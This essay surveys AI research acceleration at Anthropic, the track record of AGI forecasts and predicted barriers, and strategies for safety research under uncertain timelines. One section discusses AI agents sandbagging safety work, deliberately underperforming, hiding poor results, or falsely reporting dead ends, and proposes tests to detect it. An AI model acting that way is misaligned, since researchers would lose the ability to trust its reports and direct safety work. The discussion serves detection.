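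Anthropic has tested something close to this kind of judgment. It took 129 points in real research sessions where an employee had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model or the person had suggested the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. But on 127 other occasions, where the person had made a strong choice, models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

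Outsiders may find it hard to tell when AI passes these milestones. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, either to protect their lead or to save chips for their own work.

### Measurements from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The share of work that Claude led also doesn't determine how much faster research became. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of the time that people would have needed. If Claude did that part instantly and everything else took as long as before, research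 would be $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping with the work that people led.

The amount of code has grown far more. According to a report by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic's securities filing puts daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. To turn this into a research speed-up, a forecaster has to decide how well extra code can replace other work. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Under Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole, the speed-up is

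$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/45} \approx 1.96$$

If researchers can instead change how they work to make use of code that takes little effort to produce, the formula used for labour and computation gives $45^{0.5} \approx 6.7$. The same figure of 45 can thus support a twofold or a nearly sevenfold gain, even before adjusting for longer or worse code. Anthropic has seen Amdahl's law in practice, since human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code.

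METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt to measure progress itself. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the models had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

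METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the analysis, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't check whether AI caused it, which is the link that matters most for the feedback loop.

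Anthropic was more cautious in public than in its private report. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. A factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

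Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of progress. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training computation. With computation growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to be 3 times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much as computation. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a factor of 2 to 3. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and on computation for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster.

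Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. To make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, labour has to speed up about 3.7 times if $\alpha$ is 0.7, and about 21 times if it is 0.3. Self-reports are also unreliable. In March 2026 the median of 130 Anthropic researchers estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and cited METR's research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

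Chan and Huamani report that METR found no shortage of computation or data holding back Anthropic's progress. But AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic researchers described signs that it might soon.

A laboratory can also rely on AI without its research speeding up. In the growth model, ideas get harder to find, so $A$ can keep growing at a constant rate only if research input keeps rising, and AI may supply part of that rise. The evidence from Anthropic makes it likely that AI contributes substantially to research there, but doesn't show whether the contribution compounds.

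### Leaving problems for AI to continue

The safety agenda that follows from this view has two parts. One is to keep humans in control as AI systems build their successors. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Anthropic warns that misalignment, rare in today's models, could become more frequent and less understood as each model builds the next. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how a lab allocates its computing power.

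The other part is to prepare safety research so that AI can do it. Otherwise AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Suppose a dangerous system is four years away and making it safe would take six years. Without AI's help, safety researchers would be two-thirds finished when the system arrived. If AI made capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, they would be only a fifth finished.

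One encouraging example comes from Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave a group of Claude agents the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score depended on how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

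Preparing a problem for AI involves stating the question precisely, deciding what counts as progress, and building a test that is hard to cheat. This is difficult in theoretical subjects such as agent foundations, the study of what rational agents are and how they would reason about themselves. Researchers who expect powerful AI within a few years often conclude that such theoretical work can't produce useful results in time.

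Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that a theory that would take people decades may be worth starting now, even if powerful AI will probably arrive before they finish. The AI could then continue the work, and people can direct it better on a subject they already understand. Even an incomplete agenda lets them point to the open questions and the approaches that seem promising, so they rely less on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

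One of several objections from readers of the essay was that someone has to choose to give the agenda to the AIs. If laboratories devote most of their computation to their own projects, a theory that their leaders don't respect may never get any, so its supporters should spend time building credibility. Another reader answered that leading models will probably stay on sale to the public, so outside researchers can use them directly. That works less well if progress accelerates, because a rival model 90 days behind could be far weaker than the leading one.

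A more basic objection is that the same hours could go to monitoring or testing systems that already exist. One reader guessed that, for this reason, short timelines reduce the value of long-term research by a factor of about ten. A flawed theory might also mislead the AIs. Nesov shows that unfinished work keeps some value, but not that it is worth more than the alternatives. After a tenfold cut, a theory that would have been worth twenty times as much as a monitoring project is still worth twice as much, but one that would have been worth five times as much is worth only half as much.

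### If the AI does worse work on safety

All of these arguments assume that the AI will do its best on the safety problems it is given. Some readers of Nesov's essay doubted that it would. One objected that the AI that people want to use as a research assistant is misaligned and can't be trusted. Another thought people should rely less on the good faith of AIs doing research than on that of human researchers, which makes AI less suited to work that is hard to explain or judge.

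Suppose a model completes 16 per cent of a set of coding tasks when developers present them as capabilities research, but only 10 per cent when they present the same tasks as safety research. This would slow safety research, but people could plan for that if they knew about it. Hidden underperformance is worse for Nesov's argument because it can mislead the human researchers who are trying to direct the work. People may drop a good idea if an AI hides its poor work on a half-finished theory and reports a dead end, or keep a bad one if the AI overstates its results.

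Problems with independent checks are therefore better candidates for early handover to AI than open-ended theory, where a person often can't tell a poor effort from an honest failure. Developers can also test for underperformance by giving a model equivalent tasks with different stated purposes. For theoretical work, researchers could mix in problems they have solved but not published, and see whether the AI does as well on them as its other work would predict.

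## How past forecasts of barriers have turned out

Each of the five views relies on someone being able to tell in advance what present AI systems lack and what it would take to supply it. Researchers have been making such claims long enough that we can now check some. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive go back further, and their record is poor.

### The record on dates

A 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, remark that such predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when people make them.

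Their own survey drew 170 responses from 549 people in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about a stricter standard, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most recent figures, from a panel that answers questions every month.

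| Survey | Median forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

Between the first and last of these surveys, neural networks went from recognising objects in photographs to finishing software tasks that take a person several hours, yet the median date was ten years later in the last survey. Different samples and definitions explain some of that difference, but three of the five medians are close to the "25 years or so" that Müller and Bostrom described.

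The survey answers are also unstable. The median date for machines beating people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues add that the 2023 respondents put the full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years later. A machine that beats people at every task can presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so deployment shouldn't account for the gap.

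The 2026 panel defined AGI more carefully, as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. But its median forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put only an 80 per cent chance on that. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast ($0.5/0.8 = 0.625$), which falls between 2050 and the panel's upper quartile of 2065. The question also asked when most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, so each expert was partly forecasting the opinions of the others. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has already had to correct its report of another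 question with this kind of wording.

### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts have come true years ahead of schedule. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Each of these mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. The figure for 2030 was 20 per cent, according to AIGazine. If that 20 per cent is spread evenly over the years to 2030, the chance of success by November 2026 was about 5 per cent. By then AI had helped to settle two of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids and the Riemann hypothesis.

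In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same experts expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. But going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, or less than nine months at METR's long-run rate, so the two medians imply a sharp slowdown. AI may already have passed eight hours. If 80 per cent horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones, a model that finishes 40-hour tasks half the time has an 80 per cent horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours.

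An older set of forecasts shows the same bias. In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record, took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The superforecasters' score on this question is $(1-0.023)^2 \approx 0.95$. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

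These forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, though many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which favored the rule.

### Early guesses about the path

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and let respondents choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, picked by 47.9 per cent, followed by neural networks at 39.6 per cent, faster hardware at 37.3 and large datasets at 35.5. Today's language models combine the last three, and at most 35.5 per cent of respondents can have chosen all of them. The survey took place in the months after a neural network called AlexNet had won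 an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the deep-learning boom.

The answers depended heavily on the group surveyed. At conferences on general AI, 46 per cent of respondents chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

Researchers were more consistent about what neural networks couldn't do. In *Deep Learning* (2018), Gary Marcus quoted a list he had published five years earlier. He had written that deep learning techniques had no way to represent causal relationships, were likely to struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling", and had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". He noted that many other scholars had begun to emphasise similar limits. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped pioneer back-propagation, the procedure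 that works out how to adjust a network's parameters, had become "deeply suspicious" of it. Cremer's interviewees gave her much the same list a year or two later.

AI can now produce very long chains of logical inference, and developers still use back-propagation to train the networks that do it. The list of predicted barriers had seemed reliable because so many people agreed on it.

### Scoring the barriers from the interviews

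Cremer's interviews ended in early 2020, a few months before GPT-3 came out. They produced five disputed matters, and Cremer and Whittlestone drew three canaries from the same material. The verdicts below use these criteria:

- A barrier **fell to scaling** if a general-purpose model now does what pessimists doubted it could, on problems whose answers it can't have memorised, without a component built for the purpose.
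- Engineers **worked around** it if the network still lacks the ability but the software around it supplies enough of it to get the work done.
- It **still stands** if neither is true.

Scaling here includes reinforcement learning on increasingly hard tasks, because the optimists of 2019 expected some new ideas as well as far more computation. Someone who considers reasoning models a real change of method would judge the pessimists' forecasts more favorably.

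| Barrier | Verdict in December 2026 | How much is judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Fell to scaling | Little for using abstractions, a lot for inventing them |
| Generalisation | Fell to scaling, at a high cost in data | Some |
| Explanatory models | No clear verdict | Nearly all |
| Emergence of planning | Partly fell, partly worked around | A lot |
| Intervention | Fell on computers, still stands in the physical world | Some |
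| Variable binding | Fell to scaling | Some, since the evidence is only behaviour |
| Flexible memory | Worked around | Little |
| Positing unobservables | Fell to scaling | A lot |

*Abstraction.* OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Solving them requires manipulating abstract objects. However, the problems rely on concepts that mathematicians had already invented, so the result does not show whether AI can form fundamentally new ones, which Genewein and colleagues list as a separate barrier.

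*Generalisation.* Pessimists doubted that networks could handle unfamiliar kinds of task. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests this by putting an AI into a video game it has never seen, without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra, which had help from an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. MindStudio objects that OpenAI's chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The test's organisers called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that it doesn't prove general intelligence. The pessimists' other complaint, about data, has held up better, because language models are still trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

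Software repair is the obvious test of whether AI can build explanatory models, because finding a bug means finding a cause. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes models that repeatedly exceeded the author's expectations on very large programming jobs. But an agent that can run tests may also succeed by trying changes until the tests pass, without a compact model of what causes what. The programming results don't show which of these happened, so people's verdicts will depend on whether they think the difference matters.

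*Planning.* Models can now finish software projects that take a person about a working week, in large part because they were trained on long tasks. Engineers also helped by building coding scaffolds that keep lists of plans and subgoals and remind the model of its current goal at intervals. Optimists can therefore say that planning emerged, while pessimists can say that people had to support it. Neither group has good evidence about plans that last for months.

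*Intervention.* OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes each. An agent in this setting acts, sees the result and tries something else. Pessimists doubted that deep learning could support this kind of interaction. In the physical world, learned world models have still only carried out tasks with robot arms that take seconds. The success of language models also suggests that a system needs much less contact with the physical world than pessimists thought, at least for computer work.

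*Variable binding.* In a formal proof, a symbol has to keep its meaning from one line to the next, and a proof checker rejects any step where it doesn't. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, written in 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checkers. This is overwhelming evidence that AI can use variables correctly. It doesn't show whether the network holds the discrete, disentangled representations that Cremer and Whittlestone described, because the network could also read the symbols on the page.

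*Flexible memory.* NVIDIA supplied the clearest case of a workaround. Its engineers left the parameters of Claude Opus 5 unchanged and added a scaffold, with a memory that lasted after the model's context filled up and a supervisor that steered it away from repeating itself. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) that the score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 30.16 to 100 per cent. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected that a perfect score on the public demonstration games isn't a perfect score on the benchmark. His objection limits what the score shows about generalisation, but the increase still shows how much the scaffold added, since the model itself didn't change.

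*Positing unobservables.* The ARC-AGI-3 games also test this ability, because a player has to infer a goal that never appears on the screen. But they are a weak basis for judging this barrier, because Cremer and Whittlestone also had in mind inferring what a person intends, which is much harder to score.

Of the eight barriers, only intervention in the physical world clearly stands as the pessimists described it. This scoring favours the optimists, though, because a barrier's fall is permanent, so they can be proved right for good, while the pessimists can't because any barrier still standing may fall later. Two of the verdicts also overlap because they rest on the same set of games.

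The canaries did less well as forecasts than the barriers. A canary should come before the abilities it unlocks, and people should be able to see it arrive. Within months of the last interview, GPT-3 wrote grammatical English but still made mistakes in simple arithmetic with long numbers, so grammar, which was supposed to depend on variable binding, arrived while variable binding was still in doubt. No one announced that a model had achieved variable binding, because there was no agreed test. Anyone who had noticed it would have expected flexible memory inside the network to follow, but as of late 2026 it hasn't.

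Cremer and Whittlestone's other arrow, from flexible memory to continual learning, seems to have held up better. Both abilities are still weak within the network itself, and notes stored outside it have partly supplied each. This is limited evidence, because it is only one arrow and the two abilities are similar enough that a link between them was a fairly safe guess.

### The order in which abilities arrived

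Forecasters can also name the right abilities in the wrong order. Müller and Bostrom cite a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, who expected AI to pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality research by 2045. The school exam came before the outstanding research, but language models were passing such exams in the early 2020s, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed only a few years later instead of the forecast fifteen.

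A more serious mistake is to assume that a system with an advanced ability must also have the more basic ones. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version was ready the next day. The result also settles several other central conjectures of analysis, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions the year before.

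Yet in Hong's test for Epoch AI, published a month later, no model met the institute's standard for its employees on any task. Epoch AI graded the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two score about the same on the institute's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. They also had trouble picking out the key findings. Years earlier, Cremer had asked her interviewees why nobody could automate the discussion section of a scientific paper, which consists largely of picking out key findings and saying what they mean.

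Epoch AI is one small employer with its own standards, and two of the Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor. Even so, how hard a task is for people turned out to be a bad guide to which tasks AI would manage first. AI proved a conjecture that specialists had failed to prove for 35 years, but still fell short at writing up an analyst's results.

How a model can learn a task is a better guide to the order of progress. Models became good early at tasks with plentiful human examples, such as writing ordinary prose. They then improved fastest where software can easily check an answer, as in mathematics and programming. Redwood Research's essay on large software tasks makes the same division, and also separates out tasks that need no new ideas. Models did worst on Epoch AI's tasks, which offer neither a large stock of examples nor an automatic check. One of Cremer's pessimists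 came close to this view in 2019 or 2020, saying that deep learning suited "fairly well-defined tasks and lots of compute". The same person also had a hunch that deep learning wasn't going anywhere, and so described the order of progress correctly but badly underestimated how far it would go.

The rule is still partly hindsight, because people formulated it while watching the record it fits. A fairer test would be to rank twenty kinds of work now by how easily software can check them, publish the ranking, and see which kinds AI masters first.

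In 2023, Seth Herd expected developers to turn language models into agents by adding memory and planning software. He now writes that he was largely wrong about the speed and order. AutoGPT and similar systems, which had searchable memories and prompts for managing plans, did not quickly become useful. He thinks he was right that developers would focus on step-by-step reasoning as a stage between early language models and human-like competence. Software scaffolds became useful after models had learned to reason, and memory began to help even later.

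Herd chose which of his claims to grade, so his verdict may be generous. His mistake is still informative. He had identified most of the parts that developers went on to build, and he had a detailed model of how the parts would fit together. But he misjudged which part had to work before the others were worth having, which is what a dependency graph is supposed to show.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

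Forecasting paths to general AI also requires agreement on what counts as general AI, and in late 2026 the leaders of AI companies didn't agree. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

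His colleagues said other things in the same period. A few days before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman called AGI "like an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Hermes (2026) in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*. But 新智元 reported that Altman gave the end of 2026 as the date for AGI in a long interview in late August. According to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, company executives said they were 80 per cent of the way to AGI and would have an internal AGI system before the end of the year. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its leaders had commercial reasons to claim progress. Nobody can show that 80 per cent was too high, because nobody has said what the remaining 20 per cent consists of.

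Jakub Pachocki made a claim that outsiders could check more easily. Latent Space reported him saying that Astra was the automated AI research intern he had wanted. In October 2025, OpenAI had publicly set a goal of having such an intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own account, OpenAI met the first of these goals. But it also built the system, decided what counted as an intern and announced the result, so this success is weaker evidence than passing an independent test would be.

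Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how it is defined, as those of two Google DeepMind founders show. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or by late 2028 to late 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the highest. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Shane Legg forecasts "Minimal AGI", which needs only the cognitive abilities of a typical person. On 25 November he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent.

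Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts are compatible. If a system with a typical person's abilities arrives in 2027, one with Einstein's could follow a year or two later. Legg's standard matters more for some safety questions, since a system can be dangerous long before it can rediscover relativity. But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for a standard that is in some ways lower than Hassabis's, because it doesn't require scientific genius. Most of that 20-year gap must come from different beliefs about progress.

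### Which forecasts deserve trust

Forecasters have done best when they extended a measured trend by a year or two. Most forecasters in the 2022 tournament would have been more accurate about AI if they had followed the trend instead of expecting it to stop. Even those who follow trends have mostly underestimated progress recently. But the trends don't show how a future system will work.

Experts have also been fairly good at noticing what current systems can't do. The interviewees in 2019 and 2020 mostly described real weaknesses, and one of these, memory, remains nearly seven years later. Herd's list of missing parts has held up too. A safety researcher can reasonably expect developers to work on an acknowledged gap that costs them money, and can start studying what will happen when they close it.

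The claim that a gap can be closed only by a new kind of system has a much worse record. Pessimists made it about abstraction, generalisation and logical inference, and each time they were wrong or had to narrow the claim. This should lower our confidence in similar claims by LeCun and Byrnes, but it doesn't refute them, because their remaining examples, such as inventing new concepts and learning from little data, are among the older ones that have held up so far. The optimists' opposite claim, that scale alone will supply whatever is missing, did better but was still partly wrong. Memory came mostly from engineering rather than scale, and most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from a change in training that few optimists had described in advance.

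Forecasts of the order in which AI would gain abilities have a mixed record. People who ranked tasks by human difficulty did badly, and so did the two researchers who drew arrows between abstract mental abilities. Ranking tasks by whether models have examples to imitate or answers that can be checked fits what has happened so far. By that ranking, AI will be late to master the judgment needed to tell good safety research from bad, so people should not count on its help with that before they face systems that are superhuman at programming and mathematics.

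## Whether safety research should prepare for the likeliest path or for many

Safety researchers have to choose their projects before anyone knows which path will lead to general AI. They can study the most likely path in detail, spread their work across many possible paths and arrival dates, or look for theory that would apply to any system.

To compare these strategies, suppose there are only two possible paths to AGI. On path L, AGI is a language model with some additions, and on path N it is a new kind of learning system. Path L has probability $p$. A research group has time for one of three projects.

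| Project | Worth on path L | Worth on path N | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safeguards for language models | 10 | 1 | $1 + 9p$ |
| B: safeguards for a new kind of learner | 0 | 12 | $12(1-p)$ |
| G: theory that covers both | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The numbers are invented units of benefit. A and B each fit one kind of system closely, so they are worth more than G on their own path and little or nothing on the other. B's 12 is higher than A's 10 assuming that fewer people would have prepared for path N.

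A beats G when $1 + 9p > 7$, which means $p > 2/3$. B beats G when $12(1-p) > 7$, which means $p < 5/12$. For any $p$ between 5/12 and 2/3, the group should choose G. If $p = 0.6$, A is worth 6.4, B 4.8 and G 7, so the general project is the best choice even though path L is more likely than not.

### Betting on one path

Seth Herd's agenda, which predicts a language model with added memory and self-management, is a bet of this kind. He argues that safety researchers have little time and that developers may apply their ideas in a rush. An accurate, detailed forecast would let researchers concentrate on the failures that will occur and on remedies that a hurried developer could use. This is why, in the example, A is worth 10 on its own path and G only 7.

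Herd gives his path a 50 to 90 per cent chance. With the payoffs above, G is the best project at 50 per cent and A is the best at 90, so two people who both accept his forecast could reasonably choose different projects.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave another reason to be specific. If AI comes soon, there won't be time for a comprehensive solution, so he suggested that researchers might do better to make assumptions about the kind of AI that will arrive, so that they solve at least some cases.

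The assumptions behind preparing for one path may turn out to be wrong. Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Cotton-Barratt from before the rise of large language models, warned that researchers could spend years making deep neural networks safe and transparent, only for AGI to use a different architecture. It said AGI would probably look very different from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The best systems of 2026 do look very different from AlphaGo, but they are still deep neural networks. How narrowly research is tied to one design can therefore matter as much as which path it assumes. Methods for inspecting neural networks in general would have remained useful, but much of the work on the particular design of game-playing programs would have had to be redone.

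### Spreading the work over many paths and dates

Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, argues for spreading effort across many possibilities in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). He thinks that because experts continue to disagree about when AI will transform the world, people should consider a wide range of dates instead of adopting a "short" or "long" timeline. His own median is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

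Even forecasters known for predicting early dates give wide ranges. Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10 per cent chance that it would take until after 2050. His forecast implied a 28 per cent chance that it would arrive during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after that and 24 per cent later. On that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term had a 65 per cent chance of planning for the wrong one.

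Ord warns against using this uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who ignored a 20 per cent chance that the nearby volcano would erupt next year would be making the same mistake. He also warns against waiting for the experts to agree, since they probably won't until it is too late to do much. He wants people to hedge against general AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared, without giving up projects that take years to produce results.

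Ord illustrates this with his own work as a writer. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, write and publish it and find readers. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a new book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He once assumed there wasn't enough time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. Other slow projects he lists include founding a research field, doing foundational research and completing a PhD. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will still be the best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account.

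The date of AGI also affects the likely path. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no transformers or LLMs, so another nine years could bring comparable changes. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor say they think superintelligence is especially likely to come from present methods if it comes soon, whereas by 2035 those methods may have reached their limits and investment may have slumped for a while. They add that present methods may be unusually safe, because models pretrained on human writing learn a great deal about human values, unlike a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. If they are right, path N tends to come later and to be more dangerous.

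No individual has to prepare for every path. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people should specialise even if they agree on when general AI will arrive. Those already working at leading AI developers or in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones.

The RAND review gives similar advice to governments, laboratories and funders. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts with the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners don't wait for agreement on the probability of a war over Taiwan before they prepare for one, and they give particular attention to contingencies that are plausible, serious and poorly covered. Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are worth making in any scenario, such as the expertise to test AI systems and track their progress, from strategies that make sense only on certain timelines.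 Anyone who adopts a timeline-dependent strategy should state its assumptions and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

The review proposes two such triggers for reconsidering plans that assume a long wait: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. By late 2026 models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. Neither threshold had clearly been reached, but if task lengths kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach two-week projects around the end of the year.

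Those triggers are about dates, so a group preparing for several paths would need others, such as a leading developer releasing a model that does most of its hard reasoning without readable text, or one that changes its own weights as it works. Sarma and colleagues also advise against making any trigger automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers designed to last for years, and each time policy hardly changed. Thresholds are difficult to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI crosses one. The triggers are therefore better used to prompt a serious review than to switch projects automatically.

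### Theory for any kind of system

Researchers in agent foundations try to avoid choosing between paths. When the research institute MIRI published its agenda for this work in 2014, it argued that theoretical research could already make future systems easier to align (*MIRI posts its technical research agenda*).

One of the main problems is "embedded agency". A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself and represent all of it. A general AI would be part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world, so it could not represent everything in it. It would also have to reason about itself, and its parts might pursue conflicting goals. All of this would apply to a language model, a brain-like learner or a design nobody has thought of yet, so the theory could serve as a hedge against not knowing the path.

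In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the aim of MIRI's research as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without "accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI's researchers didn't expect their theorems to be instructions for building an AI. Soares gave the example of infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused by questions such as what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn concepts that remove the confusion. Soares thought people were still similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

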